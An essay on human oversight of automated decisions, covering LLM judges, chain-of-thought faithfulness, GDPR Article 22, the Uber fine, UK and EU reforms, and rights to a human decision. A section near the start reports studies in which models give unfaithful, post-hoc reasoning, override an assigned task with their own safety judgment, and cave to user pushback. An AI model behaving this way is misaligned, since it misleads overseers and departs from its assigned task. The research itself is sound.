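Fuller's idea of adjudication requires the decision-maker to state reasons and to respond to the reasons that other people offer. Suttle and Lillis (2026) argue in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* that a good judge is open to persuasion but does not simply side with the better advocate. They tested 20 model set-ups as judges on 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The real judges had disagreed in every case. Four models, three of which also served as judges, wrote arguments for each side, and the researchers paired these arguments at random.

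The judging models respond to argument, and partly to its legal content. If the arguments made no difference, each advocate would win about half the time, but the stronger advocate won 58 to 70 per cent of cases on average, depending on which model was judging. When the best advocate faced the worst, it won 63 to 91 per cent. Suttle and Lillis had advocate models argue against themselves, giving only one side a summary of the arguments from the real case. That side won more often in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin.

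Models also responded to things that should not matter. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11 to 58 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Some of this is ordinary variation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the steadiest model, had the 11 per cent rate, but it also departed from its usual answer about 10 per cent of the time when given no arguments. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 58 per cent rate.

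A model's resistance to argument can also be misleading. Some small models rarely changed their answers when given both sides, but when given only the side they had rejected, they switched at least three-quarters of the time. Suttle and Lillis infer that these models could not distinguish a strong argument from a weak one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model, switched in 11 per cent of cases on a high reasoning budget when the opposing argument was presented afresh, but in 55 per cent when a user made the same argument in reply to its earlier answer. The researchers attribute this to training that makes models agree with users too readily. If an agency used such a model to handle objections, claimants who pushed back could win whether or not they were right.

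### Whether a model's reasoning matches its answer

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. A model can write these reasons before its decision and still not use them, so the steps don't necessarily solve the officer's problem.

To check, researchers often add a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer, and see whether the model mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that models trained to reason acknowledged relying on such hints less than 20 per cent of the time, though other work suggests they are still more faithful than models without this training. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports an earlier experiment in which reordering multiple-choice options lowered accuracy by up to 36 per cent. The models' explanations never mentioned the order and justified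 whichever answer the models had chosen. As with the judges, something irrelevant changed the result, and the stated reasons concealed it.

*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases where it invented a plausible line of reasoning to support an answer it had been given.

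The reliability of stated reasoning varies with the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, but that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A complicated benefit calculation may therefore produce more faithful reasoning than a quick judgment about whether someone sounds truthful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that the link between the reasoning and the final answer was weaker when the model was less certain, but found no consistent relationship between faithfulness and correctness. If the same holds for benefit claims, the stated reasons will be least trustworthy in doubtful cases, when claimants need them most.

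Models can also openly state a reason they should not have acted on. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined three models that were supposed to stay faithful to a source. In 65 per cent of cases, a Claude model argued in its reasoning that the source was misinformation, then departed from it in its output. GPT-4o more typically departed from the source without saying so. The Claude model's reasoning looked responsible, but the model had replaced its assigned task with its own safety judgment. A reader could not have noticed this without knowing the original instruction.

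Programs have one large advantage over officials because anyone with access can run them again. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that proposes an explanation for something a model did, edits the prompt to test it, and collects 30 new responses. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B gave wrong answers in 26 of 30 attempts when asked which numbers a short piece of code could return. The researchers suspected that the names "max" and "min" had caused the error. When they changed these names to "a" and "b", which did not affect what the code did, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. Such an investigation costs one or two dollars.

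If a program's letter gives the $900 payment as the decisive reason for a refusal, the agency can remove the payment, run the program again and see whether the refusal stands. The agency can't test an officer's reasons this way, because the officer can't decide the same claim repeatedly with one fact changed and no memory of the earlier attempts. Spamann and Klöhn needed 31 judges to study a single case, and still could not tell what determined any one judge's decision.

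Looking inside the model has helped less so far. Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none made it easier to predict which edits would change its behaviour. But training models on the results of such experiments made them better at predicting their own behaviour, including on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Caputo suggests, more speculatively, that such advances may one day allow checks on an agency's reasoning that are impossible with human administrators.

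The first premise is therefore weak if real reasons are those that led to the decision. Programs often misstate these reasons, but so do people, and a program's misstatements are easier to expose. The premise is more plausible if a real reason is one that somebody takes responsibility for. Showing that a program's stated reason is false changes nothing unless an institution has promised to act on such errors. An agency could, for example, promise to reopen any claim where the stated reason is wrong. It would need people with the authority to reopen claims, but it would not need a person to write a paragraph under every score.

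### Why human decisions seem fairer

Another argument for human involvement is that people will not accept decisions without it. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested this in two experiments with American participants, who read about legal cases and rated how fair the procedure was. According to the National Center for State Courts (2023), the scenarios in the first experiment involved a refund for a damaged camera, bail before trial and a sentence for manslaughter, and the party concerned always lost. The researchers varied whether the judge was a human or an algorithm, whether there was a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable.

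Participants rated human judges as fairer than algorithms, but a hearing raised the ratings of both, and interpretable decisions also narrowed the gap. An algorithm that offered a hearing or an interpretable decision could seem as fair as a human judge who did not. In an exploratory analysis, the advantage of human judges seemed to come more from the belief that they were accurate and thorough than from the belief that they understood the litigant or let him speak. If this is right, people prefer human judges partly because of a factual belief that could be false, as it was for most of the bail judges who overruled their program.

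Reasons have a similar effect to hearings. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) summarises a study in which clear, individual reasons made both human and machine decisions seem fairer. In that study, the reasons also significantly reduced the difference in perceived fairness between the two kinds of decision.

People seem to want more than accuracy, however. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, had 1,919 American job seekers choose eight times between two hiring systems with randomly assigned features. Participants could see each system's error rate, which was the share of qualified applicants it wrongly rejected. A human decision-maker raised the chance that someone chose a system by 27 percentage points, about as much as cutting wrongful rejections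 from 30 per cent to 10. The option of human review after a rejection added 16 points, and a meaningful explanation added 13.

Participants did not value review more when a system made more mistakes, as they should have if they wanted it only to fix mistakes. The value they placed on human involvement itself did not pass the researchers' test for staying steady as errors rose, so the question remains open for that feature. Participants may also have doubted the stated error rates, or assumed that a human would notice something about their case that the figures did not reflect. The descriptions gave them no information about how well the human or the review worked.

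### Fair procedures and fair appearances

These experiments measure perceived legitimacy, meaning whether people regard a decision as fair and worth accepting. Actual legitimacy depends on whether the decision-maker had the right to decide, followed a proper procedure and can justify the result, and a survey cannot establish this. Perceptions still matter in practice. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia note that people obey the law partly because they see it as fair.

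The difference is clearest when the human does very little. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) found that people rated decisions by AI judges as significantly less fair than human ones, but rated decisions that combined the two much like human decisions. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) also varied how closely the human judge scrutinized the algorithm's recommendation. Across two experiments with 7,651 participants, a judge who consulted the recommendation and kept the final say seemed as fair as a judge working alone, even when the scrutiny was minimal. The effect was complete among White and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals.

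The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed program seem legitimate. An agency that cared only about appearances could hire an officer who signs decisions without reading them, and this might satisfy most of the public. In Michigan, investigators handled thousands of the fraud findings that the state later reversed.

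## Meaningful human involvement in law and practice

Adding a person to an automated process can bring an institution legal benefits as well as public acceptance. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, prohibits many serious decisions if a program makes them alone, but not if a person is really involved. Institutions therefore have a reason to exaggerate how much their staff do, and regulators and courts have to judge whether a person's involvement is real.

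### Article 22, element by element

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people have a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Britain used nearly the same words until February 2026, as the text in Fieldfisher's *Article 22* shows. The EU's Court of Justice treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so an institution can break the law even if the person affected never invokes the right.

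When the benefits agency refused the claimant because she scored 0.46, it made a decision with a legal effect, because it denied her a benefit that a statute created. Other effects can be significant without being legal. The GDPR's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. A program that chooses which advertisement she sees usually has neither kind of effect.

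A literal reading of "solely" in Article 22 would exempt any decision for which a person pressed a key. The EU's national data protection authorities rejected that reading in guidelines revised in 2018. They warned that an institution cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. This is a standard for correcting errors, and a reviewer can meet it without giving the person affected any reasons.

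A program may still decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it, or if she has explicitly consented. An institution that relies on contract or consent must let her obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. The conditions are stricter for decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

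Welfare and tax offices rely mostly on authorization by law to automate decisions. Dutch law, for instance, lets public bodies automate decisions needed for their duties, provided the program does not profile people, which means automatically evaluating their personal characteristics. In advice on whether the automated handling of tax returns needed further legislation, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), the Dutch data protection authority, called automated decisions indispensable in practice for public bodies but also saw great risks in them. A program that adds up declared income and applies a tax rate fits the Dutch rule easily, but one that estimates a claimant's chance of qualifying probably involves profiling and would need a more specific law.

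Human review before a decision helps determine whether the decision is solely automated. If it is, the safeguards for people affected include human review afterwards. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from a technology office that serves London's councils, describes both roles in British law, and EU law gives review the same two roles.

### When the score is the decision

German banks often consult a credit score from SCHUFA, a private company that estimates how likely people are to repay. A bank refused a loan to a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after SCHUFA supplied unfavourable information about her. She asked SCHUFA how it had assessed her. It gave her the score and an outline of its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to act against SCHUFA. She sued, and a court in Wiesbaden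 referred the question to the Court of Justice.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, the borrower would have to ask the bank how the score was calculated, and the bank did not know. SCHUFA, which calculated the score, did know but would owe her nothing under Article 22. The Court left the Wiesbaden court to determine whether a national statute authorized the scoring.

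After this ruling, a clerk's signature on a refusal does not settle the matter. The test is how far the refusal depended on the score. However, the Court did not define "draws strongly", and a high refusal rate is imperfect evidence of dependence. Suppose two banks each refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Staff at one bank copy the score, while staff at the other read each file and find unpaid debts in nearly all of them. Someone could distinguish the banks by giving staff a sample of the same files with the scores hidden and counting how many applicants they still refuse.

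The case concerned a score that one company sold to another. The benefits agency calculates its own scores, but the reasoning seems to extend to an officer who relies on the program to refuse almost everyone scoring below 0.5.

National authorities have since applied Article 22 to other credit checks. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the Austrian regulator ruled in September 2025 that certain automated credit-scoring indicators were unlawful, and in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

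### The fine on Uber

The largest penalty for automated decisions so far concerned drivers for the ride-hailing company Uber. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarizes the Dutch authority's findings for 2018 to 2022. Uber's software tracked how drivers drove and how customers rated them. It temporarily deactivated a driver's account if it flagged possible fraud or the driver's ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated the account if the ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

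The Reuters journalist Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the suspected frauds included taking needless detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without meaning to complete them. A program can misread evidence such as a detour. The driver may have gone around a closed road, which a reviewer could have found out by asking him.

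In 2020, a French human rights organization, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the French data protection authority (CNIL) on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. The case went to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for transferring data outside the EU.

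The Dutch authority reached its third decision on 17 August 2026 and announced it four days later. It fined Uber €824,990,000 for making solely automated decisions that significantly affected drivers and for not telling them enough about those decisions. CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention". Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". The fine is about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the legal maximum is 4 per cent.

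Uber rejects both the decision and the size of the fine. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and let drivers dispute a suspension. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never permanently closed those drivers' accounts without human review. It also denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations for low ratings, which contradicts one of the authority's factual findings. It argues that the fine is disproportionate because Uber deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

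The figure 126 matters more for the size of the fine than for whether Uber broke the law, because Article 22 protects each driver separately. It also covers only one year and excludes everyone suspended on suspicion of fraud. A better argument for Uber is that the suspensions were brief, since a short enough interruption might not count as a significant effect. That depends largely on how long they lasted and how much of a driver's income came from Uber.

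Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that close to 40 per cent of the value of all announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under legal challenge. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

If Uber does prove that employees reviewed the permanent deactivations, a court will have to ask what their review involved. Uber lost on that point in April 2023, when the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on its dismissal of drivers for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court held that it had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic. Uber then withheld information that the court had ordered it to give two of the drivers, arguing that it had to protect trade secrets. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's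 *Netherlands* reports that a lower court ordered Uber to pay the two drivers €584,000 in penalties.

### The proposed rewrite of Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22, the rule on which the Uber fine rests, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The new version would let an institution base a significant decision solely on automated processing only where a contract makes it necessary, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. These exceptions already exist, but the article would present them as conditions for automation instead of beginning with an individual right.

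The new opening might change little in practice, since the Court of Justice already reads Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions. The contract exception would change more. Regulators interpret "necessary" narrowly, so a company whose staff could reasonably make a decision will struggle to show that it needs a program to do it. The Commission would make the exception available even when a human could make the decision. An online lender could then automate refusals that its staff are able to make.

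PPC Land suggests that the Uber case would have looked different under this text, which is plausible in part. Uber could have argued that its contracts with drivers required it to act quickly against fraud, and the possibility that employees could have done the same work would not have counted against that argument. But Uber would still have had to show that suspending a driver was necessary, and to offer human intervention and a way to contest the suspension. The finding that Uber did not inform drivers properly rests on a different article, Article 13.

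EU member states agreed their position on the data protection changes on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They must still agree on a final text with the European Parliament, and the current Article 22 applies until both have adopted it.

### Britain's Articles 22A to 22D

Britain has already relaxed its rules on automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

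Article 22A makes the old regulatory standard part of the definition. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling.

Article 22B keeps the old restrictions mainly for sensitive data. A benefits agency that decides disability claims uses health data, so it may let a program decide alone only if the claimant has explicitly consented, or if a contract or a law provides a basis and there is a substantial public interest. For a claim that depends only on income, the agency can let the program decide alone as long as it provides the safeguards in Article 22C. Those safeguards require it to give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

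Article 22D lets a government minister specify by regulation that particular arrangements do or do not count as meaningful involvement. Parliament must approve these regulations. For example, a minister could specify that rubber-stamping hiring decisions does not count, or that a quick glance is enough.

The same Act has looser rules for the police and the intelligence services. The police may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided they reconsider the decision as soon as they can with meaningful human involvement. In those cases a person has to correct the program because the decision-subject will not be told anything. For the intelligence services, the restrictions cover only "entirely" automated decisions, in which no human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result, so they would not apply if an officer had a veto but never used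 it.

Outside the intelligence services, an unused power to veto a decision is not enough to make human involvement meaningful. *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on recruitment by Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out the regulator's test. The person must be able to really influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Someone who simply applies the program's output without considering whether it is appropriate does not meet the test.

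In one of the ICO's case studies, a program marks job candidates green, amber or red. The hiring manager has access to every candidate's answers and has been trained to review them all, but she concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red candidates' rejections as solely automated. The manager had the power to change them, so meaningful involvement must also require considering the individual case.

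A single process can therefore produce both human and automated decisions. If an officer at the benefits agency properly reads only a quarter of the 10,000 claims, the decisions on the other 7,500 are automated, even though she signed them all. The agency would owe those 7,500 claimants the safeguards for automated decisions, but claimants cannot tell from the letter whether their own decision was automated.

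Most employers the ICO spoke to believed that their recruitment tools only supported decisions, because managers saw the scores and selected candidates by hand. The ICO found that in practice the tools were making decisions, and that employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers with many applications from relying too heavily on the scores. It also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff in which 37 per cent automated rejections entirely. An employer cannot count the work of the experts who designed the scoring as human involvement, because they did it long before anyone applied.

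The ICO lets employers either involve someone properly in every candidate's case or admit that the decision is automated and provide the safeguards. Its fuller guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), went out for consultation on 31 March 2026, and a statutory code of practice is to follow.

### A stricter test from Parliament

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both Houses of Parliament, thinks the law does not protect people enough. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September after an inquiry of more than a year, the committee warns that people often do not know that AI is affecting them. One of the harms it heard about was software that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

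*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), an essay by a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, quotes the committee's view that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee held that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the program's output.

The committee's test is more demanding than the ICO's. An officer who mistakes the car money for wages because she saw the score first probably passes the ICO's test, since she still considered the case and could have changed the result. She may well fail the committee's, because the score led her to the mistake. To satisfy the committee, the agency might have her form a view of the file before she sees the score. Crick adds that a reviewer needs permission to act on her own judgment and enough time to do it.

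The UK Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a dedicated AI Bill with a new regulator. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that systems posing a high risk to human rights would need approval before use, and that organizations whose systems significantly affect people would have to disclose that they use AI and what for. The government had two months to respond, but Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

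### Laws that give the reviewer a task

In data protection law, a human reviewer matters mainly because her presence changes which rules apply. Some newer laws presuppose a reviewer and regulate what she does.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many that public bodies, lenders and employers use to assess people. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organization that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

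The duties in Article 14 concern errors and other risks. The article does not require the overseer to give reasons to the person affected, though the Act elsewhere provides a right to an explanation. It also does not guarantee that the overseer will catch many problems. The developer can warn a caseworker about automation bias, but the warning gives her no new facts about the claim she is reviewing.

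The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities. The untrained volunteers whom Edakoth and colleagues tested accepted up to 21 per cent of the false matches they saw. If two such people made mistakes independently, both would accept only about 4 per cent. The real figure would be higher, because people tend to make mistakes on the same faces. The volunteers also failed to accept a third of the true matches, so two of them judging independently would both confirm only 44 per cent. Losing so many true matches may be acceptable when a false match could lead to an arrest.

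The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. A separate part of the Digital Omnibus, already in force, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

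The EU's Platform Work Directive would have covered Uber's conduct. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule has no exceptions for contract or consent, and a platform cannot defend an automated suspension as brief. Platforms must also employ enough people with the competence and authority to override automated decisions, and may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Few other laws mention the fear of dismissal that an employee may feel if she keeps reversing the company's software.

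The Directive also lets a worker ask for an explanation of a decision that an automated system took or supported. If the platform suspends an account, it must give a written statement of reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. The worker can request a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks.

California has taken a different approach by regulating the reviewer's evidence. Kobie (2026), in *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) at the end of September 2026. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a human must review and corroborate the decision. According to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, workers will have the right to know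 whether AI was used to discipline or fire them, and can ask to see the data behind the decision.

Before the final vote, an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature explained that the reviewer would corroborate an output by conducting an independent investigation and compiling supporting information, such as a manager's evaluations, personnel files, the person's work, peer reviews or witness interviews. If the reviewer could not corroborate the output, or found it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer could not use it against the worker. An analysis for the California State Assembly defined "worker" to include independent contractors, which would cover many drivers and couriers.

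Unlike a signature requirement, a corroboration requirement would not be met by a manager who agrees with a program out of habit, because she has no evidence of her own. The rule also sensibly places the burden on the case for dismissal, so the worker keeps the job if the reviewer finds nothing either way.

How much this protects workers depends on whether the second source is independent. Suppose a warehouse program flags a packer as slow because his scanner fails to record every fourth parcel. His supervisor has also given him a poor evaluation, based on the same scanner's weekly totals. The reviewer then has two documents that contain the same error. The legislative analysis listed online customer reviews as possible evidence, so a company whose program flagged a driver for low ratings might try to corroborate the flag with the reviews that produced it. An employer might also deny that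 it relied "primarily" on the program.

### Risk scores and judicial discretion

American courts have mostly accepted risk scores in sentencing on the ground that a judge makes the final decision. The leading case is *State v. Loomis* (Wisconsin Supreme Court, 2016). Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The risk-scoring program COMPAS rated him a high risk for reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores at sentencing and gave him six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

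Loomis argued that he could not test the accuracy of the scores because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret. He also argued that a score derived from data about groups denied him an individual sentence. The court replied that he could check his own answers and the public records that went into the score. It held that the sentence was still individual because the judge weighed other information besides the COMPAS scores and was free to disagree with them.

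The court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and from treating it as the determinative factor. Judges must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports that contain a score must also warn judges that the method is secret, that the score describes groups, that researchers have questioned its treatment of minority defendants, and that nobody had completed a study validating it for Wisconsin's population.

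So *Loomis* makes the judge responsible for giving reasons more than for catching errors. The judge has to justify the sentence without the score, but nobody has to show that the judge can tell a reliable score from an unreliable one. One member of the court, Shirley Abrahamson, would have required judges to discuss the program's relevance, strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also admitted that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS was a problem.

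The requirement also assumes that judges can tell whether a score influenced them, which the research on judges makes doubtful. The trial judge said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. Perhaps it would, but a judge who has seen "high risk" may give more weight to every unfavourable fact in the file, and sincerely cite those facts as independent reasons. In Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, no judge mentioned the defendant's character, although it affected the rulings.

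In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin judge said that COMPAS corroborated conclusions drawn from the rest of the file, whereas California's SB 947 requires a person to corroborate the program's output. The Californian requirement is easier to check because it calls for evidence that others can inspect, rather than relying on a judge's account of their own reasoning.

### Correction, reasons or presence

The table classifies each rule by what it requires of the person involved. It leaves out duties that fall only on the institution, such as telling people that a program was used.

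| Rule | What the person must do | Role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Consider the relevant data, with authority to change the decision | Correction |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Really influence the decision beforehand, or intervene if asked afterwards | Correction |
| UK intelligence services | Have an opportunity to influence the decision | Presence |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Monitor the system, and be able to override or stop it | Correction |
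| Platform Work Directive | Decide on suspensions and dismissals, and explain and review decisions | Both |
| California, SB 947 | Investigate and find corroborating evidence | Correction, with evidence that could support reasons |
| *State v. Loomis* | Keep discretion, and state independent grounds for the sentence | Reasons |

### Signing without deciding

A nominal reviewer signs decisions that she cannot realistically change. She may lack the authority, or have it on paper but get only a few seconds for each case. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser examine this problem by asking separately whether a human is involved in a decision and whether one appears to be. Either can be true without the other. A company may advertise a service as automated while hidden workers do much of the job, and an agency may have a clerk present a result that its program has already determined.

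They argue that such mismatches make it harder for individuals to deal with a system and for society to govern it. A refused claimant who believes an officer weighed her case may spend her appeal arguing that she is honest, when she needs to show that the program misread a car sale. Legislators who see an officer's signature under every refusal may conclude there is no automation to regulate.

An agency might want a nominal reviewer to save staff time. Suppose it uses a program to decide claims and refuses 4,000 a year. Reviewing each refusal properly, at twelve minutes each, would take 800 hours. If the agency admitted that the program decides alone, and one in ten refused claimants asked for a human review lasting an hour, those reviews would take 400 hours. An employee who glances at every refusal for fifteen seconds and presses "confirm" would need about 17 hours. If regulators accept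 the glance as meaningful involvement, the arrangement that takes the least staff time also carries the fewest legal duties.

An agency has more reason to pretend that a person is meaningfully involved where the law prohibits automated decisions. In the EU, an agency with no exception to rely on must involve a person or stop using the program to decide. In Britain, it can usually keep the program if it provides safeguards. Pretending would still save it 383 hours in this example, but it would seldom need to pretend in order to use the program. The British reform therefore weakens one motive for dishonesty by allowing more automated decisions than the old rule did.

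Nominal review also creates undeserved trust, a problem that Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warned of as "human-washing". Crick cites Ben Green's review of 41 policies on human oversight. Green argues that these policies often rely on people to do things that the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably, and that the policies can give false reassurance about flawed programs.

That reassurance may harm the person who signs. According to *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, writers developed the idea of "meaningful human control" to deal with gaps in legal and moral responsibility. As Crick describes their account, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a system should respond to relevant human reasons, and that someone who understands her role should be able to bear responsibility for what the system does. An employee with fifteen seconds for each refusal cannot respond to reasons she has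 no time to read. Her name on the decision makes her easy to blame, but the people who set her workload had more control over the result.

Regulators cannot identify a nominal reviewer by how often she agrees with a program, because a careful reviewer also agrees with a good program most of the time. The time she spends on each case, the documents she opens and the evidence she adds are more informative, though an agency can fake these, for example by making her keep a file open for five minutes. It helps if the institution must prove that the review was real, as Uber had to in Amsterdam. The Dutch authority's draft guidance of March 2025, which PPC Land describes, would also require reviewers to use their power to overrule a program when the case calls for it.

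Lawmakers can reduce the incentive further by applying the same duties whether or not a person signs off on a decision. Under the Platform Work Directive, workers can ask for an explanation of decisions that a program only "supported". The AI Act treats a listed system that profiles people as high-risk even if a person makes the final decision, so a company cannot avoid that classification by adding a signature. The disadvantage is that offices must meet the same requirements whether their staff read every file or none.

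## The right to a human decision

Laws on human involvement mostly specify what an institution's staff must do. Algorithm rights, some already law and others only proposed, are claims that people subject to a decision can make themselves. Each right places a matching duty on whoever uses the program. For example, a right to a human decision would oblige a benefits agency to have an officer decide a claimant's case.

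### Bills of rights for automated decisions

Governments and researchers have gathered these claims into lists. In 2022 the White House published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives. Under the last principle, people should be able to opt out of an automated decision and have a person decide instead. The Blueprint had no legal force and Congress never enacted it. The administration that wrote it left office in January 2025.

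The European Union issued a declaration on digital rights in the same year. According to Shany's *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023), it includes a commitment to human supervision of algorithms that affect people's safety and fundamental rights. This would be of little use to the refused claimant, because an agency can supervise a system without anyone reading her file.

*Data Justice in Practice* (2022), a guide for software developers, lists rights that an individual could use more easily. These include the rights to have a person review a decision, to stay out of individual profiling and prediction, and to deal with a human instead of a robot unless there are legitimate grounds against it. Shany (2025), in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, wants a list that would apply worldwide. He discusses data protection, bias, manipulation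 and accountability, and also access to AI systems, since people can suffer when an institution fails to use a good program.

The items on these lists serve different purposes.

| Right | What it mainly serves |
| --- | --- |
| Safe systems and protection from discrimination | Correction |
| Review by a person | Correction |
| Explanation | Reason-giving |
| Notice that a program is involved | Neither directly, but people need it to use the other rights |
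| Privacy, and freedom from profiling and manipulation | Neither |
| A human instead of a program | Depends on why someone wants a human |

Someone might want a human to decide her case because she expects fewer errors, hopes for an explanation, or objects to a machine judging her at all. These motives lead to different arguments for the right to a human decision, some much better than others.

### Review, opting out and exclusion

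The African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have endorsed some right to a human decision, according to *The right to human decision*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. The paper distinguishes three forms: a right to have a human review the program's decision, a right to opt out and have a human decide instead, and a right that excludes machines from some kinds of decision.

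With a right to review, the claimant whose car money the program counted as wages can ask an officer to look at her claim again. If the officer telephones her or reads the receipt, she gets her payment a few weeks late. She may well lose again if the officer looks only at the file and the score.

Colorado will give consumers a right of this kind from January 2027. Its main limit, quoted in *The Law of Stop* (2026), is that companies must provide human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A lender could argue that reviewing the refusal of a $300 loan would cost more than the loan could earn. Borrowers who need small sums might then get the least protection.

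A right to opt out lets the claimant ask for an officer before anyone has decided her claim. The officer never sees the score, so it cannot lead the officer to mistake the car money for wages. But the claimant has to choose without knowing what the program would have done. The program pays six claimants in ten at once. If officers take two months longer, any of those six who opt out will lose two months' income.

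An agency could spare her this gamble by automatically sending claims near the threshold to an officer. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes research on this approach as still underdeveloped. Automatic referral would help the claimant, who scored 0.46, but not someone the program had wrongly scored at 0.05.

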